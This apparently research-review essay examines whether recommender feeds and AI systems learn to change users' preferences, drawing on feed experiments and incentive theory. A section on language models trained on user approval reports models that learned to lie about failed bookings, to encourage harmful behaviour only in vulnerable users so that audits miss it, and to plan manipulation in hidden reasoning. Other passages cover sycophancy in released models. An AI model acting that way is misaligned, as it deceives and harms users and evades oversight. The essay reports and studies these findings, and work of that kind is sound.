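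Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and form the main sample. Only 3,739 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues suspect that some people uninstalled the extension because they were confused about when they would get paid. Dropout was about equal across the groups, so it probably didn't cause the effect, but the people who stayed may differ from those who left. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but the new rankings had been in place for only about three to four months by the final survey in January.

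X may account for much of the effect. When the researchers left out participants who had used X in the two weeks before the new rankings began, the estimate fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the ordinary ranking on their phones.

People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms under the new rankings, mostly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The rankings did not significantly change support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

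### Moving right, growing hostile and becoming extreme

The three studies differ in what they changed and in what they measured:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Shift to one side | Hostility toward the other party | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's own ranking or none | Toward conservative opinions when switched on | No detectable change | Not measured directly |
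| Piccardi and colleagues | The number of hostile posts within X's ranking | Not reported | About 2 degrees in either direction | Not reported |
| Stray and colleagues | The ranking itself, in five ways | Not reported | Down 0.027 standard deviations | No significant change in support for partisan violence |

On a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), suppose a liberal is at −0.5 and a conservative is at 0.5. If both move 0.1 to the right, their average opinion shifts right, but their average distance from the center is still 0.5 because the liberal is now more moderate and the conservative more extreme. If only the conservative moves, the average distance rises to 0.55. If neither moves but they come to despise each other, hostility has grown but their opinions are no more extreme than before.

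To support Russell's claim, a study would have to show that users' views became more extreme. If extreme users are easier to predict, a system that had learned to exploit this should push liberals further left and conservatives further right. A shift in only one direction would not be enough, nor would greater hostility between people with moderate opinions.

The results from X partly resemble the case in which only the conservative moves. Republicans' and Independents' opinions became more conservative when they switched the algorithm on, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. The algorithm also had a larger effect on the less common beliefs about the Trump investigations, which Gauthier and colleagues take as a sign that the effect was concentrated among his more loyal supporters. So the algorithm may have made some conservatives more extreme and widened the gap between the parties on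 issues. But the researchers warn that their sample is too small to compare these subgroups reliably. And an Independent who becomes a little more conservative may still be a moderate.

Their finding on affective polarization has a similar weakness. The combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization covered 3,337 participants, of whom 2,278 were Democrats, the group whose opinions moved least. It included only 1,059 of the 2,659 Republicans and Independents. The data are therefore weaker evidence on whether the people who became more conservative also became more hostile.

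Russell's mechanism doesn't easily explain why only one side moved. X's algorithm favored activists from the user's own side for Democrats as well as for Republicans and Independents, so Democrats could have moved left. A simpler explanation is that the algorithm showed people more conservative posts, which persuaded some who were already open to such views. The experiment is good evidence that the ranking changed people's opinions, but on this explanation the change need not have increased engagement.

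Zach Groff's distinction between discovering a channel and changing preferences also applies to the newly followed accounts. Users discovered conservative activists, and the survey shows that their opinions changed as well. Nobody tested whether these users would now choose differently when offered the same set of unfamiliar posts, or whether their choices had become easier to predict.

### Does engagement require polarization?

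The evidence is mixed on whether platforms need polarized users or hostile posts to hold people's attention. Switching on X's algorithm raised engagement without detectably raising affective polarization. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, changing the number of hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

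But that experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in their control group. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if hostility attracts engagement, but either could be due to chance.

Stray and colleagues report that, across all their rankings, active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. These figures are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings combined, so the other three rankings seem to have contributed very little to them. Results for individual rankings vary more; Diverse Approval, for example, reduced time on X by half a minute a day. Time on all three platforms together fell by about 0.19 minutes, which was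 not significant at the 5% level.

When outside researchers used a browser extension to demote insults and outrage in X feeds, polarization fell and time on X rose by about 16%, from an average of roughly 3 minutes a day. So X's usual ranking wasn't maximizing the time these users spent on the site, at least on their computers. This may be partly because X scores each post on predicted responses rather than on total time. But the result is some evidence against the idea that X's ranker had learned to steer people over months to increase engagement, because a ranker that could plan that well should have found this gain.

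Four of the five rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook, three of them significantly, which looks closer to the trade-off that critics describe. But the reduction in hostility may not have caused this. Add News only inserted news articles into the feed, yet it reduced time on Facebook about as much as the ranking that pushed toxic posts down. People may have left sooner because the new posts interested them less.

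## What does the example show about the incentives of AI agents?

Russell's example illustrates an incentive that engagement objectives can create, but it is weak evidence that any deployed feed acted on that incentive. Better evidence now comes from experiments in which researchers trained language models on simulated users' approval. The models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation, but they mostly exploited weaknesses those users already had rather than changing what they wanted.

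### Four statements about incentives

Someone who says that an algorithm has an incentive to change its users could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The objective rewards influence over people | A model of how people respond, with realistic figures for what influence costs and earns |
| A system is able to find such influence | Training runs with that kind of algorithm and data, in a setting where influence pays |
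| Training made the system do so | A comparison with the same training in a setting where influence doesn't pay |
| The system represents the influence as a means to its goal | Evidence about its internal workings, or about what it does in new situations |

Krueger and colleagues use terms that roughly match the first three statements. An incentive is "present" if a behavior would improve the score, "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behavior given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. The third statement requires more than a pursued incentive, because a feed can do what the incentive favors for some other reason.

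Even the first statement depends on the system's power. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system probably has no incentive to change people if its outputs hardly affect them, because changing them would be impossible or not worth the trouble.

The fourth statement is about intention, which researchers define in different ways. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its score. A control incentive requires the same path, but the path alone doesn't establish intention. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a looser definition, in which an agent influences something intentionally if it has an incentive to influence it and does so, whatever happens inside the agent. *Strengthening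 the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a stricter definition, which requires that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects an objective.

The recommender that learned to polarize simulated users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study meets the looser definition of intention. Whether it meets the stricter one is debatable, because it only picked the action with the highest estimated reward. So some disagreements about intention are about what the word means.

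### Does it matter whether the system intends it?

In the comments on Groff's post, reallyeli wrote that the interesting part of Russell's claim was whether the algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally". Another commenter, Sam Clarke, doubted that any deployed model had goals. Training selects the model that best minimizes its loss, a measure of how badly it performs. Clarke argued that if changing users' preferences is a good way to lower the loss, it doesn't matter whether the model intends to change them.

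According to zdgroff's thread, reallyeli accepted that "intention" was unclear and asked instead whether the best explanation of why this model minimizes the loss involves changing preferences. This question concerns the third statement, and researchers could test it. He suggested letting an algorithm choose between an item people are likely to click on and one that fewer would click on but that polarizes those who do. Choosing the second item would suggest that the system had learned to give up clicks for a change in users. It wouldn't show that the system represented the change as a means, because trial and error could teach it the same choice.

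A related exchange took place among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon argued that making recommenders serve users' values would also help align much more capable systems. They guessed that this work might solve 1% to 10% of the larger problem. In their introduction, they blamed recommenders for addiction, damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization.

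Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, looked at the four sources they had linked as evidence of these harms. Two were news articles, which he disregards on principle. One seemed to be a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The last was about phones reducing cognitive capacity, and he asked why anyone should blame recommenders for that rather than, say, email. He was unsure whether there was a major problem.

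One of the authors replied that he had come to the same view of the evidence. On 18 October 2021 they amended the post to call the evidence for harms directly attributable to recommenders "quite weak and speculative", adding that their main argument didn't depend strongly on it. Five years after the original post, Sentinel, a group of forecasters, still listed the evidence on polarization as unclear.

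Shah also doubted that work on recommenders would help much with alignment. He saw the central problem as systems that act deliberately and plan in new situations, and he didn't think recommenders did this. The author answered that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a small but growing share, could carry out complex new sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah asked how the author knew this, and said that most such systems are better understood as repeating what worked in the past, with possible exceptions such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

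This difference matters most when circumstances change. Suppose a recommender has learned to show angry videos to new users because those users later watch more, but after a redesign of the site such videos drive people away. A system that repeats what worked will keep showing them until it retrains on new data, whereas one that plans could stop at once and could also find ways of influencing people that no earlier system had tried. So Shah has a good reason to treat planning as a separate danger. But the people who watched the angry videos before the redesign were affected in the same way whichever kind of system chose them.

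### Explanations that need no planner

Clarke's argument works only if the loss falls because users change. That isn't the case if a myopic ranker is simply meeting existing demand for extreme content. User demand can therefore explain a radicalizing feed even if the ranker isn't deliberately influencing users and its training doesn't reward influence.

Politicians and other creators who adapt to the ranking can also make a feed more hostile, but in that case people do the planning, not the software.

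Company testing gives Clarke's side more support. If a version of a feed wins a test because it changed users, that change explains why the company adopted it, even though nobody planned the change. Anyone looking only for deliberate influence would miss this. But company tests are short, so this is a much weaker form of Russell's mechanism than a system that influences people over years.

### Three uses of the example

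People use Russell's example as an account of what happened, as proof that a simple system can do harm, and as a thought experiment, but it doesn't work equally well for all three.

The example is accurate as history only if the third statement is true of real platforms. To test that, a company would have to train the same feed with and without a reward for changing users, and nobody has published such a comparison. The main ranking systems that outsiders know about scored the immediate response to each item. Russell's claim that the algorithms learned to change people to get later clicks is therefore a conjecture about those systems.

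The example is better evidence that a simple system can do harm through a badly chosen objective, because that requires no planning and no change in preferences. Twitter's ranker in early 2023 is a documented case, though the harm was far less dramatic than the resurgence of fascism. Its objective led it to pick political posts that users valued less than those in a chronological feed.

It is also easier to see that an objective is bad than to name a good one. A Netflix engineer who commented on Vendrov and Nixon's post wrote that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime. The engineer didn't know what it would show about people's true preferences if Netflix followed what they said and more of them canceled. Shah gave the example of a recommender that lets users ask for what they want in plain language. People might use it to look for proof that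 the other side is terrible, which could make polarization rise faster than before.

Russell ends his passage by asking readers to imagine what "a really intelligent algorithm" could do. As a thought experiment, the example needs only the first statement and some reason to think that stronger systems would satisfy the second. The simulations provide some support, including Krueger and colleagues' finding that only recommenders that were fairly accurate shifted their users when they could. But a stronger system would also be better at finding things people already like, which might work better than changing them. The thought experiment doesn't depend on what Facebook did, but it is probably more persuasive to people who believe that it has already happened.

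### Language models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when its reward is the user's approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to respond more as it had in its best-rated conversations and less as it had in its worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

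They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as to keep drinking | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying the experience | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
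| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In a further test, only some users in the therapy setting, the vulnerable ones, gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model saw a short description of each user, including character traits. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If an auditor checked the model's conversations with 100 randomly chosen users, two of those users would be vulnerable on average, and there would be a 13% chance that none were.

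The usual safeguards did not reliably help. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but in the booking setting the model being trained stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, often showed no change.

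This is good evidence for the second and third statements, at least in these settings. Before training, the model's behavior was almost entirely acceptable, and in the 2% test it did harm only where harm earned approval. The researchers made the first statement true by design when they chose what the simulated users would reward. They defend this choice by arguing that a small minority of real people plausibly give such ratings.

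On the fourth statement, Williams and colleagues let a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning where the user couldn't see it. The reasoning often included plans to manipulate the user, supposedly for the user's good. They don't treat this as proof of intent, because the reasoning a model writes may not reflect how it arrived at its answer.

The researchers also distinguish what they found from lasting changes in people. They call their finding feedback "gaming", and think "tampering" fits better when a system changes users' preferences or values. The harmful-advice setting comes closest to Russell's mechanism, because the model's first message affects what the user does, which raises the ratings later in the conversation. But the researchers call this setup unrealistic, and its conversations were only two turns long. When they tried optimizing over up to ten turns, training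 became unstable and the models didn't become significantly more harmful.

Such a model also has advantages over a feed. It can write a reply for one person, whereas a feed mostly chooses among posts that other people wrote. It also starts with a lot of information about people from its training text, while a ranker learns mostly from records of clicks. But a feed can reach the same person thousands of times over several years, and these conversations ended after one or two turns. Williams and colleagues see a similarity in training, because companies can repeatedly retrain both kinds of system on their own users' responses.

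### Flattery in released models

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made its model GPT-4o too flattering. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, cites OpenAI's rollbacks as a sign that flattery is a predictable result of optimizing for short-term approval. A rollback is good evidence that the flattery was real, but it doesn't show which part of the training caused it.

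*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences makes a model flatter users more when flattering replies are overrepresented among its highest-rated ones. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its replies before this training. Training it toward its top-rated replies will make it agree more often if 35% of those replies agree with the mistake, and less often if only 10% do. In experiments on several models and datasets, a measure of this imbalance predicted whether training increased or reduced flattery.

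But a model can be flattering before anyone trains it on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three families of open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. The models learn first to predict text, then to imitate example conversations, and finally to give the kinds of replies people prefer. On three tests of sycophancy, the versions released after the imitation stage scored at least 92% as high as those released after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

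OLMo 3 had the largest later increase, on a test of whether the model agrees with users' opinions. It scored 79.6% after the imitation stage, 81.8% after preference training and 93.5% in the final version. Most of the increase came after a further stage that rewards the model for answers a program can check, not for approval.

Flattery can also be a side effect of training for something else. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief.

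These results resemble the user-demand explanation of feeds, because in both cases the behavior can appear without any reward for influencing people. They don't contradict Williams and colleagues, who started from a well-behaved model and rewarded it directly for its users' approval. Yang and colleagues could find where the flattery came from because they had a version of the model from every stage. Outsiders have no comparable set of versions for the feeds Russell wrote about.

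### Removing the incentive

One response is to train a system so that it gains nothing by changing people. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. A user's political beliefs might qualify. The designers then don't have to decide which beliefs users should hold. They use a path-specific objective, which counts the effects of an action on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part:

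ordinary score of an action = expected reward, given the preferences that this action would produce

path-specific score = expected reward, given the preferences that a default action would produce

In the simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person would stay on the short path whatever the agent did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. It adapts to a change in the person's position but has no incentive to move the person.

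The same method would protect the moderate user in the earlier example, who clicks on 50% of ordinary items and 30% of partisan ones until ten partisan items change her. With ordinary items as the default, the system calculates her later clicks as if she had stayed moderate. By that calculation, showing her the ten partisan items loses two clicks and gains none later, so the system doesn't show them. But if she clicked on 55% of partisan items from the start, they would still score higher than ordinary ones. The method removes the reward for changing her, but the system would still show her partisan items for the immediate clicks, and she would change anyway.

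Farquhar and colleagues found this kind of drift when they tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site, since a site may reasonably earn loyalty through good service. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. The drift didn't stop, because users in this simulation always become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

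The method is therefore safe only if people are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to harm them by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people are influenced by many different sources. But they also describe a case where beliefs are not stable, in which the content a user finds most interesting might also radicalize her. Carroll and colleagues' penalty could discourage this accidental change too, but Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with no incentive to change people or to keep them the same, so that people remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

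A platform would find a path-specific objective hard to apply. It would need a causal diagram of its users and an estimate of what their preferences would have been under the default. Experiments can't provide that estimate beyond a single step, and beliefs are difficult to observe. Someone would also have to decide which parts of a person's mind count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.
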